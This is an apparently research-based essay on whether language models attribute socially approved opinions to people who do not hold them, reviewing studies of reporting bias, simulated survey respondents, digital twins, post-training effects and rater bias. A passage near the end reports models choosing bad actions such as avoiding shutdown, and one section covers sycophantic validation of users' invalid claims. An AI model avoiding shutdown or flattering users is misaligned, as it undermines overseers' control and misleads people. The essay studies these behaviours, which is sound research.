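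An outraged post can also express conventional morality. Someone who denounces a daughter for putting her father in a care home is enforcing the convention that children should look after their parents, and may sound angrier than they feel. In such cases, angry text and virtuous text both make people seem more committed to convention than they are. But people also overestimate support for harsh positions that few of their neighbours would call virtuous. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites research on American foreign policy in which most people wanted the United States to act with other countries, while many wrongly believed that the majority wanted it to act alone.

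### What people don't bother to write

Much of what people leave out of text is dull rather than shameful or controversial. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, in a year when the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes.

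Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias. They attribute it to people's habit, in conversation, of leaving out what their listeners already know and choosing subjects their listeners will find interesting. A program that judges how common something is by how often it is mentioned can reach false conclusions. Cyc, an early attempt to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that time was.

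The same habits probably affect writing about families. A woman who visits her father in a nursing home every Sunday and finds it neither moving nor terrible has little reason to post about it. A daughter who gives up her career to nurse her father might write a memoir, and one who hasn't spoken to her father in ten years might post on a forum. A model that learned only from how often each story appears would overpredict devotion and estrangement and underpredict the tolerable arrangements in between, which are common. Joan's considered wish, the flat with paid carers, is one of these arrangements.

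How people phrase things can reveal some of what they leave out. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people hardly ever write that they have two legs, but anyone who writes "Both my legs hurt" takes it for granted. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that they expected it to break. Moral expectations can leave similar traces. A woman who writes "we put Mum in a home, but she's actually happy there" reveals what she expects her readers to assume. This supports the optimists, who think that a model can learn about pressures nobody describes directly. But such phrases are better evidence of what people expect than of what they want.

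Shwartz and Choi tested this on the models of 2020 in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*. The models generalised well enough to give better estimates for things that are common but seldom mentioned. But they also overestimated very rare things, which made that part of the bias worse than in their training text. Those models were tiny by present standards, and the test covered everyday facts, not moral attitudes.

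### One correction would not fit all text

If public text always made people look better than they are, developers could reduce the weight of virtuous statements by a fixed factor. In the town where 600 of 1,000 adults privately accept nursing homes, that view's share in the text is only 25%. Multiplying its odds by 9/2 gives the correct 60%.

Now suppose someone applies the same correction to a political forum where 10% of users hold an extreme view that most people disapprove of, and those users write 40% of the posts. The odds in the text are 2/3, and multiplying them by 9/2 gives 3, or 75%. The uncorrected figure was four times the true share, and the corrected one is more than seven times it. The correction fails because it assumes that people with disapproved views speak up less than others, and on this forum they speak up more.

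Correcting each kind of source separately would work better, and the strongest version of the optimistic argument assumed that each kind has its own typical degree of candour. The survey evidence counts against that assumption, because the average bias within surveys alone ranges from about zero for religious prejudice to 14 points for support of an authoritarian regime. Part of the difference must come from the countries involved, because people in a dictatorship have more to fear from a frank answer. But a model would have to learn that too, so it would need to estimate candour separately for different subjects and places.

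Private text would not remove the need for this. A person who searches online or confides in a chatbot has a much smaller audience than Joan has on Facebook, so impression management should matter less. But people probably tell a chatbot about their troubles more often than about what is going well. Joan is far more likely to ask one about her father on the night he falls than on an uneventful Sunday.

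## Whether models attribute approved opinions to people who do not hold them

A model trained on misleading text might still judge people's opinions correctly. The most direct test is to ask it what particular people think and compare its answers with theirs. Early studies used simpler tasks. In 2024 Salecha and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires and found that their answers became more flattering when they could infer that someone was assessing them. The questions were only about the models themselves, so the results don't show how models describe other people. In 2023 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked chatbots to predict the results of dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. GPT-4 identified the main types of behaviour but overestimated people's generosity.

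Newer studies cover many more subjects, and some check each prediction against the person it is about. On average, models attribute approved opinions to too many people. They also portray people as too similar to one another, which alone can make a population look more virtuous than it is.

### Simulated voters and real ones

A simulated respondent is a language model told to answer a survey as a person with a given profile. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 of them to match the 5,441 people in a large American election survey from 2020. Each profile listed eight characteristics, including race, age, party and ideology. Three models, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, answered ten multiple-choice questions on subjects such as refugees, gun laws and gay marriage. All three are now well behind the best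 models.

Five people independently marked the most approved answer to each question. Three of them were the researchers, but they fixed their choices before looking at the models' answers. After discussion, all five agreed on nine questions. They found no approved answer to the tenth, about the state of the economy.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, measured only how much the simulated answers differed from the real ones. A later revision added a signed desirability gap, which also gives the direction:

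*D* = (*S*(model) − *S*(people)) ÷ *Z*

If the options have no natural order, *S* is the share of respondents who chose the approved answer, and *Z* is 1. If the options form a scale, *S* is the average response, numbered so that higher values are more approved, and *Z* is the difference between the highest and lowest values on the scale. For example, if real people average 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and simulated ones average 4.3, the gap is (4.3 − 3.5) ÷ 4, or +0.2. A positive gap means the simulated respondents favoured the approved answer more than the real ones.

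The table gives the average gap for each model and the gaps for five of the questions. The last column compares real liberals with real conservatives in the same way, so a positive number means liberals were closer to the approved answer.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | +0.224 | +0.117 | +0.187 | +0.43 |
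| Opioid addiction | +0.297 | +0.305 | +0.301 | +0.18 |
| Racial diversity | +0.352 | +0.322 | +0.429 | +0.44 |
| Gay marriage | +0.288 | −0.169 | +0.150 | +0.47 |
| Gun laws | −0.325 | +0.092 | +0.049 | +0.58 |
| Gender roles | +0.240 | +0.052 | −0.048 | +0.05 |

The opioid question asked whether the federal government should be doing more about addiction, should be doing less, or was doing the right amount. The approved answer is "more". Among the real respondents, 79% of liberals and 62% of conservatives chose it, as did nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents. The gap of +0.301 corresponds to about 70% of real people and almost 100% of simulated ones, so the simulation left out nearly all of the three in ten Americans who thought the government was doing enough or too much.

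Some large exceptions are not visible in the averages. The smaller Llama model's respondents chose stricter gun laws, the approved answer, 33 points less often than real people did. The larger Llama model often split its respondents between the most and least approved answers where real people preferred something in the middle. The larger model's average gap is the smallest of the three partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

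### Approved answers and left-wing answers

On all nine questions, liberals were closer to the approved answer than conservatives were. A left-leaning model would therefore produce positive gaps even if approval had no effect on its answers. Chapala and colleagues accept that on the seven most divisive questions, the gap probably measures both political leaning and the effect of approval.

A left-wing lean can't account for the whole gap. If every simulated respondent had answered the opioid question as real liberals did, 79% would have said "more", a gap of about 10 points instead of 30. On racial diversity, 82% of liberals said that it makes the country a better place to live, so the same calculation gives a gap of about 25 points, compared with 43 for GPT-4.1-mini.

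Liberals and conservatives barely differ on the question about gender roles, which asked whether it is better, worse or no different for a family if the man works and the woman looks after the home. The five judges decided that "worse" was the approved answer, but only 8% of liberals and 3% of conservatives gave it. The smaller Llama model gave it far too often, while GPT-4.1-mini almost never did. The judges may also have been wrong, because so few Americans say "worse" to an interviewer that the approved answer may well be "makes no difference".

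The researchers drew each characteristic in the profiles separately, so party and ideology were not correlated as they are in real people, and some simulated respondents were both extremely liberal and strongly Republican. This makes comparisons between simulated and real Republicans less reliable than comparisons between the two full samples.

### How the wording changes the answers

Survey researchers sometimes ask people what others think, because people find it easier to attribute an embarrassing view to somebody else. Chapala and colleagues tried something similar with models by replacing "Do you think…" with "How would this respondent assess…", which asks the model to describe a person instead of speaking as one. The average absolute gap fell from 0.314 to 0.250 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.198 to 0.155 in GPT-4.1-mini. It rose slightly in the larger Llama model, but that rise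 could be due to chance. On opioids, GPT-4.1-mini's gap shrank from 30 points to 24, mostly because some simulated conservatives stopped saying "more".

So at least two of the models contained somewhat better information about people than their first answers suggested. It is unclear why the new wording helped. It may have made the models less likely to respond as if someone were judging them, or less likely to agree with whoever was asking. The models may also be better at describing people than at impersonating them.

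An appeal to sincerity had the opposite effect on GPT-4.1-mini, raising its average gap from 0.198 to 0.263. The researchers told it that there were no correct or desirable answers, that nobody would judge it, and to answer honestly. The gap on government help with health insurance almost doubled, from 0.198 to 0.383. Nearly all the change on that question and on refugees came from simulated respondents other than strong Democrats. The gap among strong Republicans widened by 48 points on health insurance and 49 on refugees, compared with about one point among strong Democrats.

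Assurances like these can help with human respondents, who may fear the consequences of answering honestly. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the assurances instead reminded the model that it was being evaluated, but they did not test this. Or the model may have taken a request for "your genuine thoughts and feelings" literally and stopped playing a Republican. An instruction to value logic and objectivity also widened the model's gap, to 0.240. Neither instruction had a reliable effect on the Llama models.

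### The survey is not a record of private views

The real respondents were also answering a survey, and some of them may have given approved answers that they did not believe. The signed desirability gap compares a model with what people state. To compare it with what they privately hold, we would have to add another gap:

model − private = (model − stated) + (stated − private)

Suppose 70% of people tell an interviewer that they hold an approved view, 65% actually hold it, and a model attributes it to everyone. The gap between the model and the survey is 30 points, but the model is wrong about 35% of people. If a better prompt lowered the model's figure to 70%, the gap would be zero, but the model would still attribute the view to the 5% of people who only claimed to hold it.

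List experiments suggest that this second gap is usually a few points in democracies, so it is unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points. It is a more serious problem for small gaps, such as GPT-4.1-mini's five points on gun laws, which could disappear or double if we knew what people privately thought. Comparing a model's answers with ordinary survey answers also can't show whether the model can identify approved opinions that people state insincerely, because a model that treated every answer as sincere would get a perfect score.

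### Predicting one person at a time

A model can get the total right and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 70% of people say "more" about opioids and a model has no information about which ones. If it assigns "more" to a random 70%, it gets the total right but is right about only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it assigns "more" to everybody, it is right about 70% of them, although the total is wrong by 30 points. The sort of exaggeration that Chapala and colleagues found can therefore make a model more accurate about individuals when it has little information about them.

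Models have little to go on when they know only someone's demographic profile. In GPT-4.1-mini's answers, party and ideology made simulated groups resemble the corresponding real groups, but race, age and gender made almost no difference. Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that even when leading models were shown some of a person's answers to a survey of values, they predicted the person's other answers correctly only 55% to 65% of the time.

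In *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could infer people's personalities from what they say they like. Their dataset, PACIFIC, contains 1,200 invented preferences about subjects such as cooking, travel and money, labelled for high or low levels of five personality traits. Wanting to stick to a familiar routine, for example, counts as low openness. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, correctly identified high levels of the traits, but its accuracy on low levels was between 0% and 40%, depending on the trait. The model would probably not describe someone who said they liked to eat the same lunch every day as low in openness.

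Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, since a low score can sound like a criticism. They point out that the same model was right 86% of the time when it judged the options in a multiple-choice question, where its answers couldn't offend anyone. But the results for neuroticism don't fit this explanation. In PACIFIC, a traveller low in neuroticism prefers a 45-minute connection between flights to a safe three-hour one. Being calm is the approved end of this trait, yet the model recognised low neuroticism only 40% of the time. A tendency to answer "high" would explain both this result and the other errors.

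Another experiment in PACIFIC counts against both explanations. The same model was given only a person's trait labels and had to choose which of four options that person would prefer. It was right every time for high openness and never for low extraversion or low agreeableness, as either explanation predicts. But it scored below the 25% expected from guessing on both high neuroticism (7.5%), where a bias towards "high" should have helped, and low neuroticism (20%), where a bias towards what people approve of should have helped. PACIFIC is weak evidence that models attribute approved preferences to real people who do not hold them, because it used one small model and invented preferences.

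### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from a real person's earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe the largest test of digital twins so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news story or apply for a job.

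The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people with higher answers had twins with higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
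|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat but left accuracy almost unchanged. This can happen if the twins reflect how people differ from one another but give answers that are all too high or too low. Suppose two people of the same age and background answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins are in the right order, but each is off by one point, just as the demographic twins were.

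The model's limitations don't explain all of this. Even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict never reached an average correlation of 0.29. So someone's 500 old answers evidently tell us only a limited amount about their next one. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1.

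The twins erred in some consistent directions. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, theirs put more weight on an employer's environmental record, values and respect for life outside work, and less on its prestige or career benefits. Their answers more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare. Real participants thought less of people who donated to both political parties, especially if the motive seemed selfish, while the twins' answers were less harsh and sometimes approving.

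Across the 164 outcomes, correlations were lower where one answer was clearly more approved than the others. This is consistent with twins being biased towards approved answers, but it could also arise because most people give the approved answer to such questions, leaving fewer differences for a twin to predict.

Other errors have little to do with conventional morality. The twins expressed less opposition than real people to hiring by algorithm and less concern about being tracked by online advertisers. They were also more accurate than people, giving perfect answers to factual questions about fees and surcharges and choosing the textbook response much more often when a question tested judgment about numbers. The twins did not show the attraction effect found in real participants, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

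Yet the twins reproduced some irrational behaviour that the real participants did not show. Researchers have long known that more people agree to be organ donors when that is the default. In this study the real participants showed no such effect, but their twins showed a strong one. In a less familiar test of defaults, about green electricity, only the people showed the effect. Similarly, a reminder to think about accuracy made the twins choose more carefully which news to share, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on the people. The twins seem to have behaved as people do in published studies. This is another way text can mislead a model about individuals, even when nobody has concealed an opinion.

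### Averaging or approval

Many of these results would look much the same if models assumed everyone was typical. That assumption and a bias toward approved opinions would produce different results only when the approved view is uncommon. The table uses invented numbers to compare a model that gives everyone the most common answer with one that attributes the approved view to a third of the people who reject it.

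| What the model does | Gap if 70% hold the approved view | Gap if 30% hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the commonest answer | +30 points | −30 points |
| Converts a third of those who reject the approved view | +10 points | +23 points |

The opioid question doesn't help distinguish a pull towards approval from averaging, because the approved answer was also the most common. The same is true of the questions about racial diversity, refugees and health insurance, where more than half of the real respondents who leaned towards a party gave the approved answer. Gender roles are a better test, because only about one person in twenty gave the answer the judges had marked as approved. Both Llama models gave it more often than people did, which suggests a pull towards approval. GPT-4.1-mini almost never gave it, which is consistent with averaging.

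A World Values Survey question, which Chapala and colleagues used for three European countries, gives some evidence that GPT-4.1-mini also attributes approved opinions to people who do not hold them. It asked what people thought of having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Real Dutch respondents averaged around "fairly bad", and at most 40% said "very bad". Simulated Dutch respondents said "very bad" 60 percentage points more often. A model that gave everyone the average answer would have chosen "fairly bad". But "very bad" may have been the most common of the four options, so a model that always chose the most common answer could have produced the same result.

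The digital twins allow a different comparison, because most of their answers were on scales. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model starts from a default answer and does not move far enough towards the individual. As a rough formula,

twin's answer = *k* × person's answer + (1 − *k*) × default

where *k* is between 0 and 1. Suppose people average 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and *k* is 0.3. If the default is also 4, the twins will average 4, and someone who answers 2 will have a twin who answers 3.4. If the default is 6, closer to the approved end, the twins will average 5.4 and that person's twin will answer 4.8. In both cases the twins' answers are only 30% as spread out as the people's. A narrow spread therefore shows that a model is averaging, while a shifted average shows that its default is in the wrong place.

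Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' averages also differed significantly from the people's on 105 outcomes, and the difference across all 164 was about a third of a standard deviation. Clustering around the true human mean could not produce that difference. On trust, healthcare and employers' values, the averages shifted towards approved answers, so the model's default answer on those subjects seems to be too virtuous. In contrast, nearly all the twins said that their fathers had finished high school and gone no further. Saying so does not win approval, and it looks like a typical answer given to everyone.

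The two explanations are compatible, because a model can overestimate both how typical people are and how closely typical opinions match approved ones. A model that does both will be least accurate about people whose opinions are both unusual and unapproved. Chapala and colleagues suspect that the second error comes largely from post-training, but they tested only post-trained models.

Averaging also helps to explain why models can be so good at estimating social norms. In the 2025 study where they beat nearly all individual Americans, the task was to estimate how appropriate people on average thought various behaviours were. Ignoring individual differences could not lower their scores, because the average was the right answer. It is a serious fault in a digital twin, which is meant to differ from the average in the same ways as the person it represents.

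Which of Joan's neighbours a model misjudges depends on its fault. In the town where 600 of the 1,000 adults privately accept nursing homes, a model that favoured approved opinions would tell many of those 600 that they really wanted their parents at home. A model that had the true figures and averaged them would tell the other 400 that they would be happy with a nursing home. This second model would be right about what Joan wanted in March, but only because most of her neighbours wanted the same.

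## Whether the bias comes from pretraining text or from later training

Suppose Joan asks an assistant what she really wants, and it tells her that deep down she wants her father at home. The model may have learned from millions of posts like hers that daughters want this. Or it may have had a fairly accurate picture of such daughters after pretraining, then learned in post-training to give the answer raters like. If the bias came from pretraining, developers need franker text, or a model that better accounts for people who keep quiet. If it came from post-training, franker text would do little good, and developers need different ratings or instructions.

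Most tests can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because they use models that have been through both. This is true of the test in which Chapala and colleagues found a positive desirability gap. The natural remedy is to give the same test to a model before and after post-training. Developers of open models often publish both versions, and researchers call the earlier one the base model.

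### Testing a model before and after

A base model imitates many kinds of writers, so it has no consistent voice and may not answer a question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes even the finished assistant as a blend of voices learned from the pretraining text, with post-training only lightly anchoring it.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by fixing the possible answers and measuring the probability the model gives to each. But the same probability can mean different things in a base model and an assistant. If a base model gives 25% to "a nursing home is fine", that may be a correct forecast of what people in Joan's town post, whereas an assistant's 25% is a forecast of what the assistant itself will say. A fall from 25% to 5% could mean that post-training made the model more conventional, or only that the probability now describes one character's answers instead of a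 population's.

Models describe themselves more virtuously after post-training. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four pairs of models that differ only in post-training. Scores for benevolence, concern for everyone's welfare and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the rating scale. As the title suggests, these questionnaires are a poor guide to how models behave, and they don't measure how models represent other people.

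*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller who might be lying. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It also did better by about five to one when both versions received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. In single-round games, the post-trained models did better by about four to one.

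Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models to predict behaviour that people endorse, while people in long games bluff and retaliate. But "normative" behaviour here can mean either what people endorse or what game theory prescribes. In the single-round games, post-training moved predictions closer to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which conventional morality doesn't recommend. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training pulls predictions towards textbook behaviour, but weaker evidence that it pulls them towards public morality.

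### When a norm conflicts with a preference

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a test closer to Joan's situation. Each scenario in PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off) has a local norm, a person deciding what to do, and a second person affected by the decision. At least one of them would rather ignore the norm. For example, a guest at a dinner in India would like to start while the food is hot, but guests there often wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

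The researchers took the norms from two existing collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write the competing preferences. Varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people gave 318,720 scenarios. Four annotators checked a sample of 200 and judged 96% of the preferences plausible.

The table shows how often each model allowed the preference in two parts of the study, and whether post-training had raised or lowered that rate. GPT-5.4-mini has no public base model.

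| Model | Preference allowed, comparison of prompts | Preference allowed, comparison of demographic details | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33% | 74% | Towards the preference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36% | 36% | Unknown |
| Qwen | 14% | 19% | Slightly towards the preference |
| OLMo | 2% | 25% | Towards the norm |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 2% | Towards the norm |
| Mistral | under 1% | under 1% | Towards the norm |

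The absolute rates depend too much on the set-up to be a good measure of how conventional a model is. The direction in which each model moved is more informative. Llama moved sharply away from the norm, so post-training does not always teach public morality. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may favour the user's wishes, while training for respect and appropriateness favours norms. Llama's developer says it used human feedback to make the model helpful and safe, but such descriptions reveal little about the training data, and the researchers treat them only as context.

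PACT tells the model what the person prefers, so a model that chooses the norm is putting it ahead of the preference, not mistaking one for the other. In a version of the scenarios where both people would rather ignore the norm, most models became more permissive, but Mistral still nearly always followed it. This is like recommending the spare room after Joan has said that she and her father both dread it. The seriousness of the person's reason also made little difference. Averaged across models, preferences about matters such as health, safety or privacy prevailed 23.5% of the time, compared with 24.4% for preferences about minor convenience.

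Borah and colleagues also gave 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would personally do and what would be socially appropriate. The two answers differed modestly, and the difference varied by country. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow their own preference than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were slightly less willing. People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Local people may disagree about a norm that looks settled from abroad, and a model that learned the norm mostly from outsiders' descriptions would miss that disagreement.

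When the models answered the same two questions, they generally matched the majority better on what is appropriate than on what people would do. Llama, Qwen and GPT-5.4-mini chose the norm more often than people did, and OLMo chose it less often. Mistral was among the closest to people, even though it had almost never allowed a preference in the main test. This mismatch is another reason to distrust any single rate.

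The researchers also checked whether a model's answers varied most across personas in the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. So a model can often give the majority's answer with very little information about which norms people dispute.

### Which stage leaves the stronger mark

A before-and-after comparison can miss a tendency that the base model has but seldom shows. To address this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained each of two base models separately on two sets of example instructions and answers. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, in the four resulting models. Models that shared pretraining were more alike than models that shared examples, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the examples.

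The grouping was loose, though. On a standard measure of how well groups hold together, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by examples scored 0.028. The two base models also differed in basic design, which could explain some of the resemblance, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other people. Whether moral attitudes behave like cognitive biases is an open question.

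Pretraining can also affect the reward model, which a common kind of post-training uses to score answers. The reward model learns from raters' choices, but developers usually build it from a language model, so it starts with that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built from Llama to versions of "Freedom". In the researchers' own experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset such differences. Love and freedom are both socially approved, so these results concern which approved value a reward model scores highest.

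Opinions on particular issues seem easier to change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed several models through post-training. A small Llama model trained on real conversations with chatbots became 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of that training. The same model trained on a different set of examples became more supportive of immigration. Later training on raters' comparisons usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values.

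Post-training can also exaggerate whichever view is more common in its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets in which a chosen share of the answers matched the majority opinion of one group, such as Democrats, and the rest matched that of an opposing group. On the questions that the training covered, all five sequences of methods they tried produced models that favored the more common view more strongly than the data did. Most of the exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

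In Joan's town, 60% of adults privately accept nursing homes, but only 25% of public statements express acceptance. If developers used those statements as examples in post-training, and the same exaggeration occurred, the model would express acceptance less than 25% of the time. The text would have caused the drop from 60% to 25%, and post-training the further drop. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, further training on balanced examples removed the lean, but training on comparisons often removed it only with a clear majority of opposing opinions.

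### Changing what the text says

The most direct way to test the influence of pretraining text is to change it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for writing about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation such as avoiding shutdown. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in similar situations.

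The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems raised this rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about well-behaved systems still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved systems, so the gap narrowed from 36 points to 25. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved systems ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text.

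How long such effects last depends on later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models extra documents late in pretraining about dispatchers who choose ships by following a charter of rules. They then trained one model on examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 2% of those training examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. Both versions still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so a model's stated values may be a poor guide to which training shaped its behaviour.

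These experiments show that a model can learn how to behave from descriptions of characters like itself. They do not test whether moralising text about daughters gives a model false beliefs about what daughters want. Testing that would require training models on texts that differed only in how frankly people wrote about themselves, then comparing the models' predictions with people's private answers.

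Models trained only on old text provide slightly more relevant evidence. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. The smaller model continued a phrase from that period about "the Jewish question" with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, while the larger one continued a neutral opening with a birth notice. Attitudes that were acceptable in print evidently get into a model, although this was a single sample and the prompt had named the topic. The output can't show how many Poles privately shared the prejudice. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a model trained on English text from before 1930. They likewise warn that its answers do not establish what people believed then.

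### What raters could add

Even if pretraining text were perfectly candid, the people who rate answers could reintroduce public morality. Suppose a rater compares two replies to Joan, one saying that many good daughters choose a nursing home and the other that nothing replaces family. The rater privately prefers the first, but the second seems safer to defend if an employer checks the work.

A small amount of this could have a large effect. Under the usual mathematics of reward models, with an answer's final odds measured against its rival,

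final odds = odds before training × (odds in the ratings)^β

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose the two replies start out equally likely, β is 5, and 60% of raters privately prefer the frank reply. If they all rate honestly, the odds in the ratings are 3/2, and the model ends up giving the frank reply 88% of the time. If a third of those who prefer it choose the other one for appearance's sake, its share of the ratings falls to 40%, and the model gives it only 12% of the time.

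No one seems to have measured how often raters do this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, but presents this as a plausible distortion that researchers should test. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that many ratings are not stable opinions, which is a different problem from raters hiding their opinions.

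There is more evidence on whether ratings reward flattery. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic, and that human ratings might be part of the cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more validating of two answers than the less validating one.

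| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it occurs where the user is right, which counts against the idea that raters simply like to see users flattered. But the preference is strongest in the table for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred answers that did not validate such claims. Developers who collect ratings therefore have some control over the problem.

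Validating the user can also conflict with repeating public morality. If Joan says she wants a nursing home, a flattering assistant will agree with her, while a conventional one will side with her neighbours. They give the same answer only when she says what her neighbours would say, as she did on Facebook.

Some of the mechanism behind flattery also seems to come from pretraining. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the parts of one Llama model that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer already exist in the base model, and the strongest of them have more than twice as much effect after post-training as before. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never act on cues like a user's stated opinion.

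Developers also use language models as raters, and these raters can reward agreement without any human pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated rater favour flattery. Training a small Llama model against scoring rules that stressed these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training against rules that played them down. Giving already trained models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about seven points on average across 14 models. Some of the bias Joan meets may therefore depend on what the assistant has been told about her, regardless of how it was trained.

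## Whether models can predict where a person's reflection would lead

Even a perfect record of people's private attitudes would not show what they would want after reflection. A model could learn from Joan's March diary that she wanted the nursing home, but it would have to predict that she would come to want the flat. Checking such a prediction requires a record of what people wanted after they had learned and thought more. Hardly anyone collects such records about families, but political scientists have collected them about public policy for decades.

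### Opinions before and after deliberation

James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Researchers first survey a random sample of citizens on specific proposals, often on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, question a panel of competing experts, and answer the survey again. In some polls, a control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, count more than 150 such polls in 50 countries.

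In 2017, a panel of 471 citizens in South Korea considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the share who favoured resuming among those who took a side, and the share who were undecided. Together, these two figures give the results for the whole panel.

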